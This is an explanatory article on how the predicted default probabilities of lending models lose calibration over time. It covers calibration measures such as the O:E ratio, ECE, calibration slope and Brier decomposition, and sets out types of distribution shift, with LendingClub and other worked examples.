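# Loss of calibration over time in machine-learning models used for lending

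## Default probabilities and what it means for them to be calibrated

In credit-risk modelling, calibration is how closely a model's predicted default probabilities match the default rates that lenders later observe. If a model gives a thousand loans a 5% chance of default and about fifty of them default, its predictions at that level are well calibrated. Lenders fit these models to past loans, so calibration can worsen as borrowers, loan terms and the economy change. A model may still rank applicants correctly from safest to riskiest after its probabilities have become too low or too high.

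A borrower's probability of default (PD) is the predicted chance that they will default within a stated period. Lenders use PDs to set interest rates, decide whom to approve and work out how much money to hold against losses, so PDs that are too high or too low cost lenders money even when they rank borrowers correctly.

### From past loans to a prediction

A lending model uses the information a lender has on the day of the application, which comes from the form, the applicant's record at a credit bureau (a company that collects repayment histories) and, for an existing customer, the lender's own files. The lender must also define default. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for bank supervision, counts a borrower as in default once a material debt is more than 90 days past due, or once the bank thinks full repayment unlikely. For some consumer loans, national supervisors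 may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. The cutoff is a convention that lenders may have reason to change. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) notes that lenders commonly used three months in arrears, and that four might serve them better if economic conditions changed.

A default definition also needs an outcome window, the period over which the lender watches each loan. Bureau scores predict whether a person will fall 90 days behind on any debt within 24 months, according to *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* by VantageScore, a scoring company owned by the three national US credit bureaus. FICO, which produces the older and better-known US score, tracks repayment over 12 months in its own published comparison. A borrower has more time to default in 24 months than in 12, so a PD of 5% means little unless the window is known.

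Once the lender has fixed the definition of default and the window, it takes one or more past vintages (a vintage is all the loans granted in the same period, usually a year or a quarter), marks each loan as defaulted or not, and fits a model that relates the outcome to the application data. For example, if the window is 24 months and the training data are the 2022 vintage, the last of those loans completes its window at the end of 2024. The lender then fits and checks the model in 2025 and uses it in 2026 on applicants whose outcomes will not be complete until the end of 2028.

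Most of the research on lending uses one of three kinds of model. Logistic regression multiplies each of the applicant's features by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

log(PD / (1 − PD)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of default, the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random part of the data, and averages their predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. Fonseca and Lopes (2017), in *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, pointed out that machine-learning models do not necessarily produce calibrated probabilities, so a model can be miscalibrated from the day it is first used.

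### Calibration and discrimination

Stated exactly, a model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs, the share of defaulters among the borrowers who receive that value is p:

P(default | predicted PD = p) = p

Calibration is a property of predictions for a group of borrowers. A single borrower either defaults or does not, and neither outcome can show that a probability of default (PD) of 5% was wrong.

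Discrimination is how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters, regardless of how high or low its probabilities are overall. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can be calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa. For example, a model that assigns every applicant the lender's average default rate is calibrated as long as that average holds, but its AUC is 0.5, so it is useless for choosing between applicants.

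Fonseca and Lopes showed that calibration can worsen while ranking stays the same. They generated an artificial set of predictions and outcomes with an AUC of 0.91, then halved every prediction. The AUC stayed at 0.91 because it depends only on which member of each pair has the higher prediction, and a pair at 0.40 and 0.20 keeps its order at 0.20 and 0.10. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.17 to 0.26 (lower is better). The Brier score responds to both ranking and calibration, but halving didn't change the ranking, so the whole increase came from the change in the level of the predictions.

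Something similar happens with real loans. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on loans that the US online platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and applied them to its 2016 loans. Their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.637 on 2013 loans held back from training and 0.653 on the 2016 loans. Its ranking of borrowers was modest but had not worsened, so the AUC alone gave no sign of a problem. Over the same interval, however, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the average gap between predicted and observed default rates was between 7 and 8 percentage points across the models. The researchers could not tell from the data how much of the rise was a real change in borrowers and how much came from the way finished loans were selected for the file.

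The companies that sell credit scores acknowledge that a score is not a PD. The Cleveland Fed's *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* (2010) explains to consumers that a score ranks them against the rest of the US population. FICO describes its score as a tool for rank-ordering borrowers, not a fixed estimate of risk, and acknowledges that the odds of repayment at a given score shift over time, which some of its customers call "FICO drift". To get a PD, a lender needs a table of recent default rates for borrowers at each score, and the table goes out of date. According to VantageScore's *Lender FAQs*, the default risk among borrowers who scored between 621 and 640 was 55% lower over the 24 months from March 2020 than over the 24 months from March 2009. A lender still using the 2009 table in 2020 would have put the PD of those borrowers at more than twice its true value.

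### Decisions that depend on the level

Pricing is the plainest case. The expected loss on a loan is

expected loss = PD × share of the balance lost on default × balance

A lender that would lose 60% of a loan's balance in a default, and predicts a PD of 5%, has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.60, or 3% of the balance. If 7.5% of such borrowers actually default, the expected loss is 0.075 × 0.60, or 4.5%. On a balance of $10,000, the lender has allowed $300 for losses but will lose $450 on average. If the interest rate was meant to leave a profit of one percentage point after funding costs, running costs and the 3% allowance, the lender loses half a point instead.

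The same error also shifts the effective approval cut-off. If a lender approves anyone with a PD below 10%, but true default rates are 1.5 times the predictions at every level, applicants right at the cut-off default at a rate of 15%. The lender also approves everyone with a prediction between about 6.7% and 10%, even though their true default rates are above its 10% limit.

A lender calculates its loss reserves by adding up the expected losses on all its loans. Random errors on individual loans largely cancel in that sum, but a shift in level does not, because it moves every estimate in the same direction. With the figures above, a lender with $1 billion in such loans would set aside $30 million against losses of $45 million.

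Under the Basel Committee's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, banks also use their own PD estimates to calculate required capital, the shareholder funding they must hold to absorb losses beyond the expected ones. They calculate expected losses separately and compare them with their provisions, as the Committee's *IRB approach* (2019) sets out, so a PD that is too low distorts both calculations. Supervisors therefore ask about the level of PDs as well as how they rank borrowers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority treats the two as separate parts of validation. In *Validating Risk Rating Systems under the IRB Approach* (2025), it asks banks for evidence that model outputs are accurate on average across the range of their borrowers.

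The PD used for capital has a different target from the PD used for pricing. The Basel rules tie the capital PD to the long-run average of one-year default rates, drawn from at least five years of data that include good years and bad ones. Practitioners call this a through-the-cycle PD, whereas a point-in-time PD estimates the default rate of the coming period. In a recession, a through-the-cycle PD should be lower than that year's default rate, so one bad year of excess defaults is weaker evidence against a capital model than against a pricing model.

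Some decisions require only a ranking of applicants by risk. A lender with 10,000 applicants and the money for 6,000 loans can approve the 6,000 safest without knowing anyone's PD, and lenders commonly work this way. In *Comment*, a reply to Hand from inside the credit-scoring industry, Gayler (2006) stressed that to manage workloads and balance profit against volume, lenders need to control the rate at which they decline applications. If that rate is fixed, halving every PD does not change who is approved. But losses can still vary, because the 6,000 safest applicants in a bad year may default far more often than the 6,000 safest in a good one. The lender also has to price the loans, which requires more than a ranking.

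### Testing on later loans

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) defines temporal distribution shift as a difference between P_t(X, Y) and P_t′(X, Y) for two periods t and t′. Here X is the borrower's features, Y is the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and P_t(X, Y) is their joint distribution among loans granted in period t. The definition covers changes in the mix of applicants, the overall default rate or the risk of a given kind of applicant.

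The standard test in machine learning is badly suited to finding a shift in the default rate over time. The modeller sets aside a random share of the data, fits the model on the rest and measures its performance on the share set aside. If the loans come from several years, each year makes up about the same proportion of both parts. The default rate in the test data is therefore almost certain to be close to the rate in the training data, however much the rate changed from year to year.

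LendingClub's records make the point in numbers. *CredWise* (2026), a study of a credit-assessment system, divides 1.35 million of the platform's loans by date. The default rate is 19.70% for loans from 2007 to 2016, 23.12% for 2017 and 15.75% for 2018. A random split of the whole file would put a rate of about 20% on both sides. A model whose predictions average 19.7% would look correct on that test, yet would be 3.4 points too low on the 2017 loans and 4 points too high on those from 2018, if its average prediction stayed the same. (The 2018 figure deserves some suspicion. The file has only 56,311 loans for that year against 169,300 for 2017, probably because many of the newest loans had not yet reached a final outcome.)

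An out-of-time test avoids the mixing because the modeller fits the model on earlier loans and tests it on loans granted later. Fonseca and Lopes, for instance, ordered each lender's loans by date, trained on the first 60%, used the next 20% to adjust the probabilities and kept the most recent 20% for the test. HKMA's guideline distinguishes this from an out-of-sample test, which requires only that the test observations played no part in developing the model, so a random split qualifies as out-of-sample but not as out-of-time.

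Random splits understate calibration error by varying amounts, and the most direct comparison with later data comes from outside lending. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports on three models that predict clicks on advertisements, a logistic regression and two neural networks. Their calibration errors on a random split were 55%, 55% and 74% of their errors on the following day's data. Repeat runs clearly confirmed this gap only for the logistic regression, and from a second starting date one of the neural networks had a slightly larger error on the random split than on the later data. A random split can therefore make calibration error look about half as large as it is on later data, but it doesn't always. Lenders predict over years rather than days, which gives the data more time to change, but the advertising results can't be used to estimate how much more it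 changes.

Even an out-of-time test relies on past loans. Hand made this argument in 2006 with records of 92,258 customers who had taken out 24-month personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. He built two classifiers on customers from among the first 5,000, a simple linear one and a more flexible decision tree, and followed their performance on later customers. The tree did better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by around the 40,000th customer. In lending, as Hand put it, "the data are always retrospective". The bank could not know the full outcomes of its first 5,000 loans until two years after it had made the last of them, and by then it was dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer. The tree would therefore have gone into service just as its advantage was fading. Hand measured the cost of misclassified customers rather than calibration, but the delay is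 the same for both.

Gayler agreed and gave figures from practice for the delay. Lenders must wait at least a year for a reasonable number of loans to default. Collecting enough applications, preparing the data and installing the model take more time, so the oldest data are commonly three years old when the lender starts using the model. Hand wrote that lenders update their rules every few months, but Gayler reported that models commonly stayed in use for three years and sometimes for more than five. On Gayler's figures, a model could easily be scoring applicants based partly on loans made six years earlier.

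Longer intervals between collecting the data for a score and using the score occur today. VantageScore built version 4.0 of its score on consumer data from 2014 to 2016. By May 2026 the US housing finance regulator had approved that version for mortgages that lenders deliver to the government-sponsored buyers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026). A mortgage lender that adopts it gets a ranking fitted to borrowers from a decade ago and has to use newer loans to find the current default rate at each score.

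## How calibration error is measured

For each loan i, an out-of-time test gives the lender the model's predicted PD, pᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Every measure of calibration pools loans, which can conceal errors. The invented portfolio below is the example used throughout. A model gave each of its 10,000 loans one of four PDs, and the loans' outcome windows have all ended.

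| Predicted PD | Loans | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | Observed default rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 120 | 3% | 1 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 210 | 7% | 2 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 280 | 14% | 4 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 260 | 26% | 6 |
| All loans | 10,000 | 630 | 870 | 8.7% | 2.4 |

### Observed-to-expected ratio and reliability table

The simplest measure divides the number of defaults that occurred by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its PDs:

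O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

Here the ratio is 870/630, or 1.38, so 38% more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted. A ratio of 1 means the model predicted the total number of defaults correctly. Much of the literature on these measures comes from medicine, where models predict illness instead of default. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of calibration and places the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes at the lowest, because it concerns only the average prediction.

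The top four rows above form a reliability table, which compares predictions with outcomes at each level of risk. Default rates exceeded the predictions at every level, by 50% among the safest borrowers (3% against 2%) and by 30% among the riskiest (26% against 20%). Real models rarely give many loans the same PD, so the analyst sorts the loans into bins of similar PDs and compares each bin's average PD with its default rate.

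### Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability table to one number. If bin b holds n_b of the N loans, with an average PD of p_b and a default rate of q_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − q_b|

In the example, the ECE is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 6, or 2.4 percentage points. This equals the overall gap between 8.7% and 6.3% because all four errors are in the same direction. If the predictions had been too high in some bins and too low in others, the ECE would have exceeded the overall gap.

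The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 100% into intervals of the same length, while equal-frequency (or equal-mass) bins each hold the same number of loans. The choice matters in lending because most PDs are low. In the 18 consumer-loan datasets that Fonseca and Lopes assembled, the median default rate was around 6%, so the first of ten equal-width bins, from 0 to 10%, would often hold most of the loans.

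A wide bin can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out within it. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 loans a probability of default (PD) of 2% and 4% of them default, while it assigns another 1,000 a PD of 8% and 6% default. A single bin from 0 to 10% has an average PD of 5% and a default rate of 5%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Two equal-frequency bins separate the groups and give an ECE of 2 percentage points. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind on real data, even with 15 bins.

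Narrow bins can overstate calibration error, because chance differences between predicted and observed rates count as error. If a model correctly predicts a 5% default rate for 10,000 loans, splitting them at random into ten bins of 1,000 will show an average gap of about 0.55 percentage points. A hundred bins of 100 loans will show about 1.7 points, although the true error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports experiments with image classifiers in which the number of bins that gave the least biased estimate changed with the sample size, and equal-frequency bins were generally less biased than equal-width ones.

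In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how language models state their confidence, switching between the two kinds of bin changed the ECE by up to 3.7 points for the same predictions. An analyst who tries several binnings can therefore choose one that makes the model look better calibrated. Shoeibi and colleagues guarded against this in their LendingClub audit by fixing ten equal-frequency bins as their reference before they looked at any results.

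Calibration error can also be measured without bins. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) recommends sorting the cases by predicted probability, adding up the differences between outcome and prediction one case at a time, and recording how far the running total strays. For the example portfolio, the total rises to 240 more defaults than predicted, or 2.4% of the loans.

### Calibration intercept and slope

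A reliability table shows where the errors are but needs many defaults to fill its rows. A logistic regression of the outcomes on the model's own log-odds summarises the pattern in two numbers:

log-odds of default = α + β × log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here α is the calibration intercept and β the calibration slope. A calibrated model has α = 0 and β = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, so low PDs are too low and high PDs too high relative to the average. A slope above 1 means they are too compressed. Xu (2026) points out in *Which Loans, Not How Many* that multiplying every log-odds by the same positive constant changes the slope but not the ranking, so the AUC cannot reveal this error.

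For the example portfolio, the regression gives a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.31, so the spread of the predictions is about right but their level is too low. Some analysts hold the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which then measures the level alone. This gives an intercept of 0.37, so the true odds of default were about e^0.37, or 1.45, times the predicted odds.

When the slope is far from 1, the intercept from the two-number regression is easy to misread, because it describes a loan with a PD of 50% and few loans have one. In the LendingClub audit, the random forests had a slope of about 0.58 and an intercept of about −0.62 on held-back loans from 2013, the year of their training data. The negative intercept suggests PDs that are much too high, but putting a PD of 15.6%, the average default rate that year, into the regression gives a default rate of 16.8%, so the level was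 nearly right. On the 2016 loans the slope was 0.64 and the intercept was −0.04, which is close to the ideal of zero, but a PD of 15.6% now corresponded to a default rate of about 25%, so the level was much too low.

Fitting only the slope while holding the intercept fixed causes a different confusion, because a change in the level can look like a change in the slope. In Xu's test on models that predict when homeowners will repay a mortgage early, the fitted slope had a correlation of −0.96 with the level. The correlation was the same in a simulation where the true slope never changed. A lender that wants to know whether the slope has changed should therefore fit the intercept too.

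### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures score each loan separately and average the results, so they need no bins:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A defaulted loan with a PD of 5% adds 3.00 to the log loss and 0.90 to the Brier score before averaging. With a PD of 0.1%, it adds 6.91 and 0.998. The log loss therefore penalizes a near-zero PD on a defaulted loan far more heavily than the Brier score does, and a few such loans can dominate the log loss. For the example portfolio, the log loss is 0.273 and the Brier score is 0.0753.

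Both are proper scores, meaning that a model achieves the best expected result by predicting the true probabilities. But both also reward good ranking and depend on how many borrowers default. To separate these influences, consider a group of loans with the same PD, p, and a default rate of q. A share q of the loans scores (1 − p)² and the rest score p², so the group's Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

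Now average over all the groups, with weights w_b for their shares of the loans, and write ȳ for the overall default rate. The average of q(1 − q) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of the group default rates around ȳ. The result, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out, is

Brier score = Σ w_b(p_b − q_b)² − Σ w_b(q_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is the reliability error, which is zero for a calibrated model. The next is resolution, which measures how well the model separates borrowers with different default rates, and the minus sign means that more of it improves the score. The last is outcome variance, which depends only on the default rate. It is also the score of a forecast that gives every loan the average rate, so a model beats that forecast only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the decomposition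 in 1973, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to other proper scores, including the log loss. (With bins that mix different PDs, the equation holds only approximately.)

For the example portfolio, the reliability error is 0.0008, the resolution 0.0049 and the outcome variance 0.0794. The model missed more than a quarter of the defaults, yet calibration error makes up only about 1% of its Brier score because the score squares each error. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a prediction 10 percentage points too high adds only 0.01 to the expected score. By comparison, the expected score rises by 0.07 when the true probability rises from 10% to 20%, even if the model predicts both probabilities perfectly.

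The decomposition also shows that a perfectly calibrated model can have a Brier score above zero. When p = q in every group, the reliability error is zero but q(1 − q) remains, so the model's expected Brier score is the mean of p(1 − p). With PDs of 3%, 7%, 14% and 26%, the example model would have been calibrated and still scored 0.0745. A model scores zero only if it predicts 0 or 1 for every loan and is right every time. Fonseca and Lopes were therefore wrong to write of the Brier score B, "In a perfectly calibrated model B will be zero." The error matters for interpreting their benchmark because the Brier score was its only measure of calibration, and a difference in that score may come from ranking or from the default rate.

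Hoessly's simulations, based on US health survey data, show that a low Brier score can be misleading. In the data, 26% of people smoked, and predictions equal to the true probability of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Only 7% had osteoporosis, and predictions of it scored 0.064 even after Hoessly raised each one 10 percentage points above the true probability.

### When the default rate rises

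The same problem arises when a lender compares one model's Brier scores from different years. In the LendingClub audit, the logistic regression's Brier score worsened by 0.0469 as the default rate rose between the 2013 and 2016 loans. The two lower rows of the following table apply the decomposition to the audit's published figures and do not appear in the audit itself.

| | 2013 loans | 2016 loans | Change |
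|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 15.60% | 23.28% | +7.68 points |
| Brier score of the logistic regression | 0.1278 | 0.1747 | +0.0469 |
| Outcome variance, ȳ(1 − ȳ) | 0.1317 | 0.1786 | +0.0469 |
| Resolution minus reliability error | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | about 0 |

Outcome variance rose by as much as the Brier score did, so the difference between resolution and reliability error, shown in the bottom row, stayed the same. Other figures in the audit show that both resolution and reliability error rose. The unchanged difference therefore does not mean that the model's calibration held and the year was simply harder to predict, and Shoeibi and colleagues did not claim that it does.

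The ECE on the 2016 loans was at least 7.1 points for every model. An average of squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, so the reliability error was at least 0.071², or about 0.005. For resolution minus reliability error to remain 0.0039, resolution must have been at least 0.009. If the reliability error in 2013 was close to zero, as one would expect of a logistic regression tested on loans from the year of its training data, resolution was about 0.004 that year and had more than doubled by 2016.

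Resolution can grow this much with little change in ranking. Suppose two kinds of borrower default at rates of 10% and 20%, and everyone's odds of default then rise by a factor of 1.64, roughly as LendingClub's average did. The rates become 15.4% and 29.1%. The gap between them widens from 10 points to 13.7, and resolution almost doubles because it depends on squared differences. The logistic regression's ranking had also improved slightly, which raised resolution further. These gains hid the damage from PDs that were now far too low.

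Testing two models on the same loans removes the problem, because the outcome variance is then the same for both. Shoeibi and colleagues also trained models on 2016 loans and compared them with the 2013 models on the same 2016 test loans. The newer models' Brier scores were 0.0076 lower on average. Part of that gap came from slightly better ranking, but its size is consistent with a reliability error of 0.005 or more in the older models.

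### Errors that cancel between groups

A reliability table can be perfect even when the PDs for some groups of borrowers have large errors. Suppose a lender gives 5,000 salaried and 5,000 self-employed borrowers a PD of 10%, and in the first year both groups default at that rate. In the second year, 7% of the salaried borrowers and 13% of the self-employed default. There are 1,000 defaults each year, so the O:E ratio stays at 1 and the ECE at zero. The Brier score also stays at 0.09, which in the second year is the average of 0.066 for the salaried borrowers and 0.114 for the self-employed.

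The lender now overcharges salaried borrowers and loses money on the self-employed. If enough salaried borrowers find cheaper loans elsewhere that the self-employed make up 70% of the portfolio, the overall default rate rises to 11.2%. The error is visible in the overall figure only after this shift, but the O:E ratios of the two groups, 0.7 and 1.3, would have shown it a year earlier.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined calibration by race and gender in 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute model on the same borrower data, without race or gender. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's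 model appeared to make the same errors, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names and location, and they could not tell whether the errors were growing because the loans came from a single year.

Evidence from more than one date is scarce. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census data on race. Among people with a credit score of 650 in 2016, 61% of Black, 47% of White and 39% of Asian people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within four years. The Federal Reserve had found a difference in the same direction between Black and White borrowers with equal scores in 2003. The two studies used different scores and outcome windows, so they suggest the difference lasted but can't show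 whether it grew. VantageScore found no such difference in its 2022 analysis, which used the racial makeup of ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and attributed it mainly to using ZIP codes instead of individual records.

### How many defaults each measure needs

Checking groups of borrowers separately leaves fewer defaults in each check. If loans default independently and default is fairly rare, the 95% margin of error on the ratio of observed to expected defaults (O:E) is about ±20% with 100 defaults and ±10% with 400. Real margins are wider, since a weak economy makes many borrowers default at the same time.

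The other measures need more data. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended at least 100 events (defaults, in lending) and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. They simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with about 43 events. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the estimated event rates ranged from about 60% to 100%. In one example in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, estimating the calibration slope precisely required 531 events.

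In the example portfolio, which has 870 defaults, the calibration slope has a margin of error of about ±0.09. With 100 defaults, the margin would be ±0.25. The standard error of the portfolio's Brier score is 0.0023, almost three times the reliability error that a lender would be trying to find.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can confuse or miss | Defaults needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | PDs too low or too high overall | Opposite errors cancel | About 100 for ±20%, 400 for ±10% |
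| Reliability table | Errors at particular levels of PD | Opposite errors within a bin cancel | At least 200, more with many bins |
| ECE | Average size of the errors across bins | Chance gaps count as error; no direction | At least 200, more with many bins |
| Calibration intercept and slope | Shifts in level; PDs too spread out or too compressed | Intercept misleads about level when the slope is far from 1 | At least 100; 531 in one worked case |
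| Log loss | Overall quality of the PDs, especially near-zero PDs on defaulted loans | Mixes calibration, ranking and the default rate | No general rule; a few loans can dominate |
| Brier score | Overall quality of the PDs | Mixes calibration, ranking and the default rate | 870 were too few in the example |
| O:E ratio by group | Opposite errors in different groups | Errors within each group can still cancel | 100 to 400 in every group |

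## Changes in borrowers, outcomes and the economy that break calibration

A lender can measure how far its PDs have drifted from default rates without knowing why. For a fixed model, the cause is always some change in P(X, Y), the joint distribution of borrower features and outcomes. There are two ways to split that distribution into parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

In covariate shift, the mix of borrowers, P(X), changes, but the default risk of borrowers with given features, P(Y | X), stays the same. In label shift, the overall default rate, P(Y), changes, but the distribution of features among defaulters and among non-defaulters, P(X | Y), stays the same. In concept shift, the default risk of borrowers with given features, P(Y | X), changes.

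Label shift also changes the default risk at given features, so its definition overlaps with that of concept shift. A common taxonomy avoids this by using "concept shift" only when either the mix of borrowers or the overall default rate stays the same. Tasche attributes this taxonomy to Moreno-Torres and colleagues in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022).

In the invented example below, 80% of borrowers in one credit-score band are at first salaried and default at a rate of 2%. The other 20% have irregular earnings and default at 12%, so 4% of the band defaults. The lender records the type of income, and its model correctly predicts 2% and 12% for the two groups. Each of the four changes raises the band's default rate to 7%, while the model still predicts 2% and 12%.

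| | Salaried share | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, irregular earners | Average PD | Actual default rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 2% | 12% | 4% | 4% | 0.71 |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 12% | 7% | 7% | 0.69 |
| Label shift | 79% | 3.6% | 19.8% | 4.1% | 7% | 0.71 |
| Concept shift, irregular earners only | 80% | 2% | 27% | 4% | 7% | 0.81 |
| Concept shift, salaried only | 80% | 5.75% | 12% | 4% | 7% | 0.58 |

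### What each shift does to calibration and AUC

Under covariate shift, the model stays calibrated because its predicted probability of default for each group is still right. Its AUC still falls slightly because AUC depends on the mix of borrowers, so a lower AUC does not prove that a model has deteriorated. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle".

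The principle requires the model to be right at every feature value. This is stricter than calibration, because a model can be calibrated when its errors for different borrowers given the same PD cancel out. Hand wrote that a change in how cases are selected does no harm if the features include everything that predicts the outcome and the model's form can express the true relationship. He thought it would take "a brave person" to assert that both conditions held.

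Multicalibration is a less demanding condition that requires predictions to be calibrated within each of a large collection of overlapping groups. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), earlier work showed that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift if the collection is rich enough. The guarantee in a theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) depends on how closely the groups can represent the change in mix. For example, a model that is calibrated separately for salaried borrowers and irregular earners stays calibrated however their shares change. Multicalibration doesn't help with groups that the lender can't identify from its data.

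Under label shift, every borrower's odds of default rise by the same factor, here 1.81. Every PD is too low, but the AUC stays the same because it compares defaulters' scores with non-defaulters' scores, and the distribution of scores within each group has not changed. If the model was calibrated beforehand, the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept rises from 0 to 0.59, the natural logarithm of 1.81.

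Lending data probably never follow this pattern exactly. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) restricts label shift to problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, whereas a borrower's circumstances come before the default. But the pattern can still be a good approximation. If a downturn multiplied everyone's odds of default by 1.81 and left the mix of the two groups at 80/20, 6.8% of the band would default, and each group's default rate would match the one in the label-shift row.

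Concept shift can raise or lower the AUC. When only the irregular earners become riskier, the AUC rises to 0.81 because the model already ranked them as riskier, but their predicted PD is now 15 percentage points too low. When only the salaried borrowers become riskier, the AUC falls to 0.58. The ratio of observed to expected defaults is 1.75 in both cases.

In both cases, irregular earners also remain the riskier group, so the lender can correct the PDs without changing the ranking. Tasche's 2025 paper calls this situation "posterior drift", in which each borrower's new risk is an increasing function of the old one. If salaried borrowers had become the riskier group, this adjustment would not be enough, and the lender would have to retrain the model.

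### A variable missing from the data

Now suppose the lender does not record the type of income. Its model gives everyone in the band a PD of 4%, which is calibrated while 80% of them are salaried. When the mix moves to 50/50, 7% default, although neither group's risk has changed. The default rate at a given score is an average over the income types u:

P(default | score) = Σ P(default | score, u) × P(u | score)

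Only the last factor, the share of each income type at that score, has changed. Someone with the full data would call this covariate shift, but to the lender it is concept shift, because borrowers with the same recorded features default more often than before. The lender can't detect this change from its score distribution, because every borrower is still in the same band.

Tasche's 2022 paper shows that this problem is general. Covariate shift is "fragile", meaning it can become another kind of shift when features are dropped, unless the remaining features carry all the full set's information about the outcome. Label shift remains label shift when features are dropped. For example, if the joint distribution of scores and income types among defaulters stays the same, so does their distribution of scores alone, and the same is true for non-defaulters.

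The lender could raise the band's PD to 7%, which would be right on average for the new mix. The lender would still overcharge salaried borrowers and undercharge irregular earners, and if the old mix returned, the PD would be 3 points too high. Recording the type of income would solve the problem as long as each group's risk stayed the same.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs a case of this kind from real data, with a model trained on data from West Virginia and applied in Maryland. The training data leave out education, so a difference in education between the two states looks like a difference in outcomes among people with the same recorded features. According to the paper, adding a missing feature can cost less than collecting enough data from the new population.

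Missing variables may be common in tables of this sort. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models on census and traffic data, mostly by training in one place and testing in another. They found 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, over half the loss came from changes in the outcomes of cases with the same recorded features, which they suspected was due to missing variables. A model trained to predict income in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, but only 2.1 once they added a variable for how well people spoke English.

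None of these data concern loans, and they measure accuracy rather than calibration. In the one highlighted comparison over time, from 2010 to 2017, concept shift (changed outcomes at the same features) accounted for only 13% of the loss in accuracy. These results therefore don't justify assuming that lending models lose calibration over time mainly through concept shift.

### How lending events fit the types

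Few real events cause only one type of shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) points out that a change in one unobserved variable can produce covariate, label and concept shift together. For instance, the closure of a large local employer might raise card balances, which the lender records, and also make default more likely at any given balance.

| Event | Shift in the lender's data | Usual effect on existing PDs |
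|---|---|---|
| Recession | Concept shift, close to label shift if everyone's odds rise by a similar factor | Too low |
| Looser approval policy | Covariate shift if the lender relaxes a rule about recorded features; concept shift if it drops checks that its data do not record | Too low if unrecorded checks are dropped; otherwise depends on the model |
| New product or sales channel | Covariate shift if the data describe the new terms and customers fully; otherwise concept shift | Either direction |
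| Changed data definitions | Concept shift, often overnight | Either direction |
| Competitors take the better borrowers | Covariate shift if they select on features the lender records; otherwise concept shift | Too low if they select on unrecorded features |

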